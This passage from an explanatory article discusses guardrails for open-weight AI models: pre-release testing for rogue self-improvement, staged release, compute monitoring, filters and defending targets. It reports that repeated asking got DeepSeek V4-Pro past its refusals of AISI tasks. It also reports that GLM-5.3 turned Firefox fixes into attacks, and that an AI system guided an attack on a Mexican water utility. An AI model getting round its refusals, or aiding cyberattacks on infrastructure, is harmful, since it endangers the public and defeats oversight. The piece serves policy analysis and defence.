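Customers who switched to open-weight models because of such restrictions would mostly end up using Chinese ones. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The switch may be fine for a translation service, but it would move some AI research from companies with partial guardrails to computers where nobody is required to have any.

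### Guardrails for open-weight models

Because a developer can't add guardrails to a model that others have already downloaded, most of the useful measures come before release. The developer should test the model as a determined user would run it, with good scaffolding, some further training and its safeguards removed. For rogue RSI, the tests should include whether the model can improve itself or train another model. Refusals shouldn't count for much as evidence of safety. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again a few times and it complied.

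The developer would also need a safety margin for training methods that nobody has invented yet. If fine-tuning might double a model's capabilities within two years, the developer should withhold any model that reaches half the dangerous level. Sometimes the developer will withhold a model that would have been harmless. That is a loss to people like the broadcaster in New Zealand, though they seldom need a model that can do frontier AI research.

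Developers face little pressure to run such tests. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing some leading models has apparently left out open ones.

Staged release gives everyone more time before a model's weights become public. A developer can first offer the model through its own servers, then give the weights to selected researchers under contract, and publish them only if nothing alarming turns up. Every stage except the last can be reversed, and outside tests must happen in the early stages to affect the decision to publish. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 after its developer, Moonshot, had published the weights, which would help people prepare but would be too late to affect the decision to release them.

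After an open-source model is released, compute is the main thing left to control. Governments could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent thousands of AI chips for months and to ask what they are training. This would catch a self-improvement loop on the scale of Kimi K2.5 if it ran on rented chips, but not if it ran in a government's own data centre. It would also catch less each year. If training becomes three times as efficient annually, a run that takes 460 chip-years today will take only 17 chip-years three years from now, and a company could hide that among its ordinary work.

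Filters are less promising. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against written rules. A hospital that runs an open-weight chatbot might well install it, but someone who wants an unrestricted self-improving agent will leave it out.

The remaining option is to defend likely targets. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that exploits them. But some fixes create a risk because they become public before users receive them. Epoch AI reports that, in that interval, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Software makers could respond by shortening the interval.

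Other defences are more ordinary. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos told the senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker to the network that runs the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The login attempts failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that many small and medium-sized American utilities still don't have the staff or money to monitor their networks properly.
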